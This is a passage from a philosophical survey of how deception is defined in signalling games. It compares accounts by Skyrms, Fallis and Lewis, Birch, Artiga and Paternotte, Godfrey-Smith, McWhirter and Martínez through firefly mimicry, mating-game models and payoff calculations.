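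Sobel's comparison avoids some faults of the openness baseline. A sender always has some strategy that isn't deceptive, and nobody can deceive a receiver who ignores every message. But where full disclosure is possible, Sobel counts telling part of the truth as deceptive, so an amphibious female who could make her type known would deceive the male by sending M1 in System 1.1. Another difficulty is that Bayes' rule does not determine what a receiver would conclude from messages that nobody sends, so whether a given message is deceptive can depend on beliefs that observed frequencies don't determine.

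### Giving the flash a meaning

In *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), Fallis and Lewis still hold that a male who sees the flash learns something true, namely that the sender is either a Photinus or a mimic. But they now think that mimicry misleads and deceives him. They explain this by giving the signal propositional content, meaning a claim about the world that can be true or false. If the flash means "I am a Photinus", a Photuris who sends it misrepresents herself, however many others do the same.

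Skyrms's own account of content cannot provide this. For him, a signal's propositional content is the list of states it doesn't rule out, joined by "or". Birch gives a short proof in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that such content is never false. For it to be false, a sender would have to use the signal in a state that the signal rules out, but a signal rules out a state only if senders never use it there. The flash therefore means "Photinus or Photuris", which is true when a Photuris sends it.

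Birch proposes that a signal means what it would convey at the nearest separating equilibrium, an equilibrium in which each state has its own signal. If the population is not already at one, the nearest is the one closest to its present behavior. If the game has none, Birch uses the one that the smallest change in payoffs would create. In the firefly game, one could change the payoffs so that Photuris females no longer benefit from imitating the flash. Only Photinus females would then send it, so it would mean "Photinus".

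Skyrms and Barrett prefer to look at situations in which sender and receiver want the same thing. A Photinus female and a Photinus male both gain if he finds her, and between them the flash goes with a receptive Photinus. That is the flash's content, which a Photuris uses when she imitates it. They compare this with fake designer handbags, which don't change what the brand name means even if most sellers using the name sell fakes. The comparison suits animal signals because in some species most alarm calls are false.

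They also object that Birch's nearest equilibrium may not be close to what the players actually do. Suppose sender and receiver have the same interests and there are three states. The sender uses signal 1 in the first two states, and in the third she uses signal 2 49% of the time and signal 3 51% of the time. The nearest separating equilibrium may assign signal 2 to the second state, so on Birch's account signal 2 would mean a state in which the sender never uses it. Skyrms and Barrett would say that it means the third state, because that is how the players use it.

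Shea and colleagues derive a signal's content from the benefits that keep it in use. Skyrms and Barrett apply this method to their four-state game, in which males approach if and only if they see the flash. Senders benefit from the flash when a Photinus is ready to mate and when a Photuris is ready to eat. Receivers benefit only in the first case. The content includes only states in which both sender and receiver benefit, so the flash again means "I am a Photinus, ready to mate".

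All three accounts make the Photuris's flash false, but Fallis and Lewis object that existing accounts of content also misclassify some cases of withholding information as deception. System 1.1 shows how this could happen on Birch's account. Terrestrial and amphibious females share M1, but at a separating equilibrium only one of the two types could use it. If terrestrial females use M1 at the nearest such equilibrium, every amphibious female who sends it says something false, and vice versa. The two equilibria are equally near, so Birch could say that M1 has no determinate content. But a slight difference in how often the two types send M1 would make one equilibrium nearer, and then one type would count as deceiving males merely by being vague.

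An account based on benefits has the baseline problem too. If we compare the male's payoffs in System 1.1 state by state, M1 helps him with a terrestrial female and hurts him with an amphibious one, so M1 would mean "terrestrial" and the amphibious female's signal would be false. If the baseline is instead his average uninformed payoff, M1 helps him with both types, so it would mean "terrestrial or amphibious". The second comparison fits Shea and colleagues' own view that the amphibious female only withholds information. Skyrms and Barrett's proposal does not apply to M1, because neither type that sends it has the same interests as the male.

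Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal's content depends on "which signalers are okay with honesty". A Photinus female loses nothing if the male knows exactly what she is, whereas a Photuris female would lose her prey, so the flash takes its meaning from the Photinus females. In System 1.1, both types that send M1 would do worse if the male knew their type, so there seems to be no reason to treat one type's use of M1 as genuine and the other's as an imitation. The proposal therefore separates mimicry from vagueness where Fallis and Lewis want it to.

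The criterion seems to fit their earlier example of deception outside equilibrium less well. In System 3.2, an S2 female who sends M1 would do better if the male knew her type, so honesty suits her as well as it suits the S1 females. If that is enough to include her type in the content, M1 means "S1 or S2" and her signal is not false, although it makes the male less accurate on every standard score. One might accept this, since she has no reason to hide her type. But then a signal can make the receiver less accurate without being false, so a definition of deception has to specify whether it requires a false meaning or a loss of accuracy.

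### Deception as mimicry

Skyrms thought it important to define deception in terms of information and avoid false content. In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte (2023) argue the opposite, that the definition should rest on false content. On their account, a trait mimics a model if its function is to cause in the receiver the same representational state that the model would cause, and if it does this by being a partial copy of the model. A representational state is an internal state that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. The mimicry is deceptive if the trait's function is to cause that state when the state's content is false.

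A Photuris flash meets this definition whether one Photuris in a hundred sends it or all do, because its function is to put the male in the state that a Photinus would put him in. Not all mimicry is deceptive. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste bad, so a bird that has eaten one learns to avoid both. The bird can't tell them apart, but the resemblance doesn't work by making the bird mistake one for the other. Artiga and Paternotte say that the resemblance merely hides the truth, much as M1 does in System 1.1.

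Their definition also covers deception without signals. A stick insect looks like a twig, and twigs don't send signals. The philosopher Vladimir Krstić also thinks such cases count against theories built on signaling. He instead calls a state deceptive if its function is to mislead and it does so. This leaves open what counts as misleading. If misleading means reducing accuracy relative to the prior, the established Photuris again doesn't count as a deceiver. Artiga and Paternotte avoid this by requiring a false representation. They also report that Fallis and Lewis answered the twig case by treating twigs as "degenerate senders" with constant interests. A twig is no worse off if a bird knows it is a twig, so the criterion of honesty can still distinguish it from the insect.

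The mimicry account has its greatest advantage when no honest senders remain. Suppose that every Photinus female disappears from a meadow, so that only Photuris females flash, while males keep arriving from elsewhere and answering the flashes they see. The probabilities that match current behavior go from (0, 0.05, 0.95) to (0, 1, 0). By the accuracy test, the flash now gives the males fully accurate information about what is there, yet they still fly down to it. Fallis and Lewis's assumption of best replies excludes this case, since a male who responded well to those probabilities would stay away. But the actual males' behavior is still adapted to the old frequencies, and judged by those, the flash may mislead them badly.

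Accounts of content that depend on current use also have trouble with this case. No pair of fireflies in the meadow has a common interest in the flash, so Skyrms and Barrett's method gives no way to determine its meaning. On Birch's account, the flash may already mean "Photuris", because each remaining state has its own signal. A function can outlast the circumstances that produced it, so on Artiga and Paternotte's account the flash can still have the function of making males represent a Photinus.

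Biologists have found real cases of mimics living where their models don't, and explain them by gene flow between populations, changes in the range of either species, or different forms of selection. Other mimics never had a particular model. The caterpillar of the moth Hemeroplanes triptolemus looks like a snake but not like any one species, and orchids of the genus Diuris resemble a whole group of yellow and brown pea plants. Artiga and Paternotte therefore allow the model to be a type that has no actual instances. They can then also treat a lie as a copy of what an honest speaker would have said, even if nobody has spoken that sentence before.

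A drawback of Artiga and Paternotte's account is that the receiver must represent something. Skyrms wanted a theory that applied to bacteria, and a player in a signaling game needs only payoffs and a rule for responding. Artiga and Paternotte say that bacteria deceive only if they have some minimal form of cognition, and that cases without it merely resemble deception. Their account also needs a theory of what a representation is about. They don't choose one, but they think a simple theory based on functions would do. On such a theory, a state in the male represents a Photinus if some mechanism in him has the function of producing that state when a Photinus is there. The predator's flash is then deceptive because of what the male's response evolved to detect, regardless of the present odds of meeting a mate.

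## Overuse, misuse and whole codes: tests that do not ask about accuracy

Peter Godfrey-Smith, an early critic of Skyrms's definition, proposed a test of deception that does not depend on false content or a measure of accuracy. In a passage that Fallis and Lewis quote, he distinguishes "the maintaining and the non-maintaining uses of the signal". Maintaining uses help keep the arrangement between senders and receivers stable. Non-maintaining uses would undermine it if they became more common, and Godfrey-Smith counts them as deceptive.

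This fits the familiar fact that people who lie too often stop being believed. It also fits much of what biologists know about mimicry. Artiga and Paternotte point out that when harmless animals copy a dangerous one, the warning pattern risks becoming less effective as the copies multiply. The pattern that monarch and viceroy butterflies share works better the more common it is. Of these two cases, only the harmless copies count as deceptive on Godfrey-Smith's test.

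Fallis and Lewis make the idea exact. Suppose senders became more likely to use signal M in state S, and everything else stayed the same. If, at some higher probability, the receiver would do better by changing its present reply to M, then sending M in S is a non-maintaining use.

This gives the expected answer in Shea and colleagues' example of costly mating signals. A signaling male has an even chance of being high quality. If low-quality males sent the signal any more often, and the two possible mistakes were equally bad for the female, she would do better to refuse.

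The test also avoids one of the accuracy view's problems with fireflies. On the invented patch of grass, a male who loses eight times as much by being eaten as he gains by mating should stop approaching once more than a quarter of the Photuris females flash. At any lower rate, more flashing would eventually keep males away, so the flash is deceptive by this test. That result doesn't change at 10.5%, the rate at which the flash stops misleading on the log score. But if the male loses only 1.5 times as much as he gains, he should approach even when every Photuris flashes, so none of the mimics, including the first, would count as deceptive.

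### When honesty undermines the arrangement

Fallis and Lewis's counterexamples both come from System 1.2, where terrestrial and amphibious females give the wrong signal 2/9 of the time. The male takes both types to the beach, and he will choose somewhere else only if he becomes more than 80% sure which type a female is.

Even if amphibious females always send M1, the misleading signal, the male's probabilities after M1 are (7/16, 9/16, 0). The water is then worth 5.6 to him and the beach is still worth 8, so his reply doesn't change. M1 from an amphibious female makes him less accurate on every standard score, but it is a maintaining use.

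Suppose instead that amphibious females send M2, the informative signal, more often. If they send it with probability z,

P(S2 | M2) = z / (z + 2/9)

which rises above 8/10 once z is above 8/9. The male then does better in the water, so M2 from an amphibious female is a non-maintaining use. The same calculation applies to terrestrial females with the two signals exchanged.

| Use in System 1.2 | Probability of the true state | Male's reply if the use becomes more common | Deceptive on Godfrey-Smith's test? |
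|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial female sends M1 | 1/3 to 7/9 | changes above 8/9 | yes |
| Terrestrial female sends M2 | 1/3 to 2/9 | never changes | no |
| Amphibious female sends M1 | 1/3 to 2/9 | never changes | no |
| Amphibious female sends M2 | 1/3 to 7/9 | changes above 8/9 | yes |

If deceptive signals have to mislead, the test classifies all four of these uses wrongly. This happens because females get 10 only while the male is unsure of their type, so honesty threatens the arrangement more than lying does. The arrangement starts to break down before the rate reaches 8/9. Once amphibious females send M2 more than about 81% of the time, M1 becomes such good evidence of a terrestrial female that the male responds to it by going to dry land, where she gets 2.

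The formal test considers only the male's reply to the signal whose use increases. If amphibious females sent M1 more than 17 times in 18, M2 would come mostly from terrestrial females, and the male would start taking M2's senders to dry land. A broader test could count this change as a disturbance caused by overuse of M1. But overuse of the honest signals disturbs the arrangement much sooner, so the broader test would still not separate honest uses from misleading ones.

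Fallis and Lewis consider requiring that the receiver go back to what he would have done without a signal, as if he had stopped listening. M2 from an amphibious female meets this condition too, because an uninformed male also goes to the water. But after M2 he goes because he has become more than 80% sure that she is amphibious, so he is not ignoring her. A better test might be whether he would gain less by listening. That would clear M2, since more honesty from amphibious females never lowers his payoff. It would also clear the misleading M1, because the beach guarantees him 8 with either type, however often she sends M1.

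Imagining that the senders themselves become more common does not help either. This version would count the fireflies' flashes as deceptive, which the test failed to do. If a male loses 1.5 times as much by being eaten as he gains by mating, all Photuris females flash, and mates stay as common as before, then raising the probability of a Photuris from 0.05 to just under 0.07 would be enough to keep males away. But if terrestrial females became about 15% more common than amphibious ones, the male in System 1.2 would start answering M1 by going to dry land, so a terrestrial female's honest M1 would again count as deceptive.

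System 3.2 is a harder case for Godfrey-Smith because the deception seems clearer. Place 1 is still a best reply to M1 even when every S2 female sends M1, so their use of M1 is maintaining.

### What counts as undermining

Martínez (2015), in *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games*, had already argued that deceptive signals can become arbitrarily frequent without undermining the transfer of information. According to Fallis and Lewis, he uses a different test, by which the use of a signal in a state is non-maintaining if always sending that signal in that state would move the receiver from answering different signals differently (a separating strategy) to answering them all the same way (a pooling strategy).

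Fallis and Lewis object that this test gives the wrong result for one of Martínez's own examples. Senders in that example always use M1, except in S2, where they use it only sometimes. If they always used it in S2 too, the receiver would receive only M1 and would always perform the same act. He would still respond differently to another signal if he ever received one, so he would not have adopted a pooling strategy. Yet Martínez regards M1 in S2 as non-maintaining.

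The difference shows in an imaginary office where healthy employees always say "fine" and sick ones say either "fine" or "sick". If the sick ones all started to say "fine", the manager might take everyone's temperature. She would then do the same thing every morning, but she would still send home anyone who said "sick". On Fallis and Lewis's version, the false "fine" is non-maintaining because her reply to "fine" has changed. Their version seems closer to what Godfrey-Smith meant, although it is debatable how much a reply to a signal that nobody sends should count, since neither selection nor practice keeps that reply in place.

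They also dispute Martínez's example of deception without non-maintaining uses. They think the example does contain one, because if senders always used M3 in S1, the receiver would abandon his earlier reply to M3. Both sides still conclude that deception need not undermine itself.

If deception undermined itself, it might seem unable to last. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, consider this objection to their own view that a deceptive trait must have evolved to cause errors. They answer that a trait can be an adaptation even if it works only while it is uncommon. Some male scorpion flies imitate females, collect the insects that other males offer as courtship gifts, and give them to real females. The trick has never spread to every male, but nobody doubts that it evolved because of what it does.

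### Using a signal differently from everyone else

The accuracy test and Godfrey-Smith's test both work even if every sender follows the same rule. McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, instead defines deception relative to the population of senders. A sender deceives if she misuses a signal, meaning that she uses it differently from the average sender, and this benefits her and harms the receiver.

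The receiver doesn't know whom he is dealing with. He knows only how senders use the signal on average, and he replies accordingly. As Fallis and Lewis state the conditions, sender G misuses signal M in state S if

1. P(S | M from G) > P(S | M from the population), and
2. for some other state S′, P(S′ | M from the population) > P(S′ | M from G).

In other words, the receiver gives the truth less probability, and some falsehood more, than he would if he knew G's own habits. The second condition follows from the first because probabilities add up to 1. If the true state is more probable given G's signal than given the population's, some other state must be less probable.

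In his dissertation *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, McWhirter applies the definition to begging chicks and bluffing mantis shrimps. The chicks appear in the Sir Philip Sidney game, a standard model in which one animal may ask for food whether or not it is hungry and a relative decides whether to give it any. Suppose most chicks beg mainly when they are hungry, but one begs all the time. When that chick begs on a full stomach, the parent assigns a lower probability to the chick being full than it would if it knew this chick's habits.

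Comparing two posteriors captures an error that comparing a posterior with the prior can miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hawk, some food or nothing of interest is equally likely to be near. Birds of one species always call when there is a hawk. They also call 4/5 of the time when there is food, to scare off rivals, and are otherwise silent. After a call, the probabilities are 5/9 for a hawk and 4/9 for food. One rogue bird calls only when there is food. When she calls, the other birds flee and she eats alone.

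By the accuracy test, her call does not mislead her listeners. There is in fact food, and the probability of food rises from 1/3 to 4/9 because the call rules out "nothing". All three standard scores improve. But a listener who knew her habits would be certain that there was food. Her actual listeners flee only because they treat her call as if it came from an ordinary bird, and McWhirter's comparison isolates this mistake.

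On the log score, McWhirter's first condition is in fact an accuracy test with a different baseline. Misuse occurs exactly when the receiver is less accurate than he would have been had he known the sender's habits. The conditions are all-or-nothing in the form Fallis and Lewis give, but this equivalence suggests a way to grade them:

degree of misuse, in bits = log₂[P(S | M from G) / P(S | M from the population)]

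For the rogue bird, the degree is log₂(9/4), or 1.17 bits, which measures how much the listener loses by not knowing who is signalling.

### Rogues who are more reliable than average

Fallis and Lewis argue that misuse is not necessary for deception. If every sender follows the rule in System 1.2, none of them uses M1 differently from the average, so an amphibious female who sends it is not misusing it. Yet she misleads the male, and Fallis and Lewis think she deceives him.

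According to Artiga and Paternotte, McWhirter thinks a uniform population can contain misinformation but no deception, because receivers have already learned how senders use each signal. He would therefore agree with Fallis and Lewis that M1 in System 1.1 does not deceive, but his reason implies that M1 in System 1.2 does not deceive either. It also implies that the ordinary birds that use alarm calls to scare rivals from food 4/5 of the time are not deceiving them. That is hard to accept, since the main difference from the rogue is that the ordinary birds also warn of hawks.

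A more serious problem is that a sender can misuse a signal by being more reliable than everyone else. In Fallis and Lewis's example, the population's use of M1 moves the probabilities of S1, S2 and S3 from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), as would happen if senders always used M1 in S1 and S2 and used it half the time in S3. A rogue sender uses M1 only in S1 and S2. A receiver who knew her habits would assign the probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0).

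When the rogue sends M1 in S1, the probability of the true state is 1/2 given her habits and 2/5 given the population's. The probability of S3 is 0 given her habits and 1/5 given the population's. Both conditions hold, so she misuses M1. But her signal makes the receiver more accurate. He would have learned even more if he had known how careful she was. Fallis and Lewis say it would be a stretch to call her signal deceptive even if she benefited from it.

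The payoff conditions don't always exclude such cases, though they may usually do so because a careful sender seldom gains by being underestimated. Suppose System 1.2 describes players who each meet all three states on different occasions. Seven ninths of them always use M1 in S1 and M2 in S2, while the other two ninths swap the two signals. The overall frequencies are the same as before, so the male's probabilities and acts are too.

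An honest player who sends M1 in S1 misuses it, because the male gives S1 a probability of only 7/9, while a male who knew her habits would be certain of it. If he had known the state, she would have got 2 instead of 10, and he would have got 10 instead of 8. McWhirter takes these payoff comparisons from Skyrms, so under the definition the honest player deceives the male. Her grade is 0.36 bits, compared with 2.17 bits for a player who swaps the signals and sends M1 in S2. To separate the two players, the definition would need a threshold or a requirement that the signal also make the truth less probable than it was before.

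The example also shows how the dispute with Kant could reopen. McWhirter says that his definition allows universal deception at equilibrium. In the four-type game that Skyrms used against Kant, suppose each pair of types has its own two signals and two ninths of the players swap them. The male still goes to the compromise place after every signal and every sender gets the maximum payoff, so this is an equilibrium. Every sender also misuses every signal, to her advantage and at the male's expense. But seven ninths of the players always follow the same code, and Kant would probably not have regarded this as universal lying.

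The test is also hard to apply to the firefly or to the mating games as Fallis and Lewis describe them. There the state is the sender's own type, which never changes. If the male knew who the female was, he would know the state for certain. Every female whose type he is unsure of therefore misuses her signal, and only the payoff conditions can distinguish the deceptive signals from the rest.

Artiga and Paternotte raise a different objection, that misuse depends only on what senders do at one moment. Suppose a sudden mutation makes part of a population start misusing a signal. McWhirter would immediately count this as deception if the payoffs met the conditions for it. Artiga and Paternotte think it is more like a collective mistake, because the signal's effect on receivers has not yet helped it to spread. The objection also bears on Fallis and Lewis, who treat a misleading signal as non-accidental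 if selection will make it more common. Whether one accepts the objection depends on whether one thinks a deceptive signal must already have spread because of its effect on receivers, or need only tend to spread.

### Whole codes and their distortion

In *Deception as Cooperation* (2019), Martínez questions the practice of judging one signal at a time, which all the tests so far share. He argues that signals are only a means of connecting states to acts, and that senders and receivers care about the whole connection. To describe this connection, he uses rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect communication.

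Compressing a recording can make the file smaller at the expense of quality. Rate-distortion theory gives the least information needed to keep the loss below a chosen level. In a signaling game, the sender has a rule for encoding states as signals, and the receiver has a rule for decoding signals as acts. Martínez calls this pair of rules a code in the published version of the paper. A code gives each act a probability in each state. Its rate is the mutual information between states and acts, which is the average number of bits of information that the act provides about the state. The channel that carries the signals must have enough capacity for that rate.

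The payoffs supply the measure of loss. For each player, the distortion from performing an act in a state is

(highest payoff − payoff obtained) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

where the highest and lowest payoffs are those in that player's whole table. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest rate of any code whose average distortion is no more than D.

In the simplest game with three equally likely states, both players get 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise. With no communication, the receiver is wrong two thirds of the time, so the distortion is 2/3. Perfect communication takes log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58. Reducing the distortion from 2/3 to 1/3 takes only 0.33 bits, and removing the remaining errors takes the other 1.25.

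If the players' interests differ, each has their own measure of distortion, and a code has to keep both within limits. Martínez takes this idea from Richard Blahut, who suggested it in 1972 for data that two users need for different purposes. A surface gives the lowest rate for each pair of limits. It depends on the payoffs and on how common the states are, so one can calculate it before the players have settled on any rules.

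Martínez applies this to the game behind Systems 1.1 and 1.2. Both players' payoffs run from 0 to 10, so a player's distortion is 1 minus a tenth of that player's average payoff. The table shows three codes for which no other code would make one player better off without making the other worse off.

| Code | Female's average payoff | Male's average payoff | Distortion for female, male | Rate in bits |
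|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1.1, best for the female | 10 | 8.7 | 0, 0.133 | 0.92 |
| Midpoint | 7.3 | 9.3 | 0.267, 0.067 | 0.74 |
| Best for the male | 4.7 | 10 | 0.533, 0 | 0.92 |

All three are better for both players than no communication, which gives the females an average of 4 and the male 6.7. In the code that is best for the male, terrestrial females send one signal and the other two types share another. The male goes to dry land after the first signal and to the water after the second.

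The two codes at the ends have the same rate, so the male's lower payoff in System 1.1 isn't due to a lack of information. He gets 0.92 bits, as much as he would need for a perfect payoff, but the signals separate aquatic females from the rest, and he needs them to separate terrestrial females. A measure of accuracy that treats all the states alike can't show this difference.

Martínez sees the two codes as symmetrical. If the female manipulates the male in System 1.1 by withholding a distinction, then the male manipulates the female in the other code by refusing to go to the beach. It would be arbitrary to call only one of these manipulation. He adds that fairness does not determine one best compromise, but the midpoint is a reasonable choice for a team that wants to respect both players' interests.

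### A fair code with a misleading signal

At the midpoint, the females follow this rule:

- A terrestrial female sends M1 with probability 0.3 and M3 with probability 0.7.
- An amphibious female sends M2 with probability 0.7 and M3 with probability 0.3.
- An aquatic female always sends M2.

The male makes his best reply each time, going to dry land after M1, to the water after M2 and to the beach after M3. M3 moves his probabilities to (0.7, 0.3, 0), for example, so the beach is worth 8 to him and dry land 7.

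When an amphibious female sends M3, the signal lowers the probability of her true type from 1/3 to 0.3, and she gains and the male loses as much as in System 1.1. On Skyrms's definition she deceives him, even though the code as a whole is a fair compromise. Martínez also lists M2 as deceptive on that definition, but this seems to be a mistake. Females who send M2 get exactly what they would have got if the male had known their type, so the signal fails the definition's payoff condition.

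M3 also fails the accuracy test. When an amphibious female sends it, the male's log score worsens from 1.10 to 1.20, his Brier score from 0.67 to 0.98 and his spherical score from 0.42 to 0.61. Martínez reports the same result in a note. The table gives the test results for the rest of the code.

| Female and signal | Share of plays | Probabilities after the signal | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
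| Terrestrial sends M1 | 10% | (1, 0, 0) | informs | informs | informs |
| Terrestrial sends M3 | 23% | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | informs | informs | informs |
| Amphibious sends M2 | 23% | (0, 0.41, 0.59) | informs | misleads | misleads |
| Amphibious sends M3 | 10% | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | misleads | misleads | misleads |
| Aquatic sends M2 | 33% | (0, 0.41, 0.59) | informs | informs | informs |

M3 from an amphibious female also seems to meet Fallis and Lewis's condition on benefit. She gets a payoff of 10 from M3 and 2 from M2, so under the replicator dynamics amphibious females will send M3 more often. Terrestrial females will too, for the same reason. Eventually both types always send M3, which is System 1.1 with different labels, and M3 no longer misleads. Martínez acknowledges that of all the best compromises, only the two at the ends are equilibria. A cooperative designer might choose the midpoint,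 but selection wouldn't preserve it.

The fairness of the code doesn't depend on the misleading signal either. The same acts would follow with the same probabilities if every female revealed her type and the male chose between places at random, for instance taking a terrestrial female to dry land 30% of the time and to the beach 70% of the time. Nobody would be less accurate, and each player's average payoff would be the same. But the male would no longer be making his best replies, because he would do better to take a terrestrial female to dry land every time. The code alone therefore can't show whether anyone has been misled, because it records only which acts follow which states, not what the male could infer from the signals.

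Another compromise keeps the male's best replies. In *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, a forum post by Zack Davis, the sender distinguishes the first two states with some probability and otherwise uses one signal for both. If she does each half the time and uses a separate signal for aquatic females, the average payoffs are again 7.3 and 9.3. The shared signal moves the probabilities to (1/2, 1/2, 0), as the empty cup did, and the other signals reveal the type, so no signal misleads on any standard score. This code uses slightly more information (0.79 bits instead of 0.74) and needs a fourth signal. Players with a very narrow channel might have a reason to prefer the code with the misleading signal, but it is no fairer than this one.

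Martínez does not dispute that M3 misleads, or that misleading plus benefit captures much of what people mean by deception. He objects to calling it manipulation or exploitation. Fallis and Lewis could agree with him on this, since on their view a deceptive signal can be part of an arrangement that serves both sides.

### Whether a word in a shared code can be deceptive

Davis extends the point with the example of a public health agency during a shortage of face masks. The agency advises people not to buy masks, because panic buying would leave too few for doctors. Someone who takes the advice as a report about how to avoid infection will call it dishonest, but someone who looks only at the code will see an agency choosing signals that lead to good acts. On the second view, calling a signal deceptive makes no more sense than calling a word in a language wrong.

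Davis accepts that a word can be wrong. Senders choose which states to group under one signal, and they can do so to help receivers decide or to control their decisions. Davis thinks the difference is worth noticing even where "lying" is not quite the right word. The accuracy test captures part of that difference, since a listener who comes to believe masks are useless has become less accurate whether or not doctors benefit. But it would miss a grouping like System 1.1's, which the females have reason to keep because of what it makes the male do.

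One reader replies that the mask strategy looks good only in a single-round model, because the agency loses credibility and has less influence the next time it speaks. This is Godfrey-Smith's idea extended over time, with receivers punishing deception by withholding the acts that senders want. It explains why people object to lies, but it doesn't identify which statements are lies, because an audience can also stop trusting a source that was honest but unlucky.

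Another reply comes closer to McWhirter. Most people use a code in a way that reliably helps listeners who take signals at face value, and deceivers are the senders with whom this way of listening fails. Since listeners can't easily tell who the deceivers are, they must put up with being misled, trust everyone less or spend effort on checking. Deceivers are parasitic, on this reply, because honest senders bear part of that burden. The reply gives the rest of the population a role without making an unusually careful sender a deceiver, because listeners who take her at face value do even better than usual. But it needs a standard for how well listeners normally do, which could be either their payoffs or the accuracy of their beliefs.
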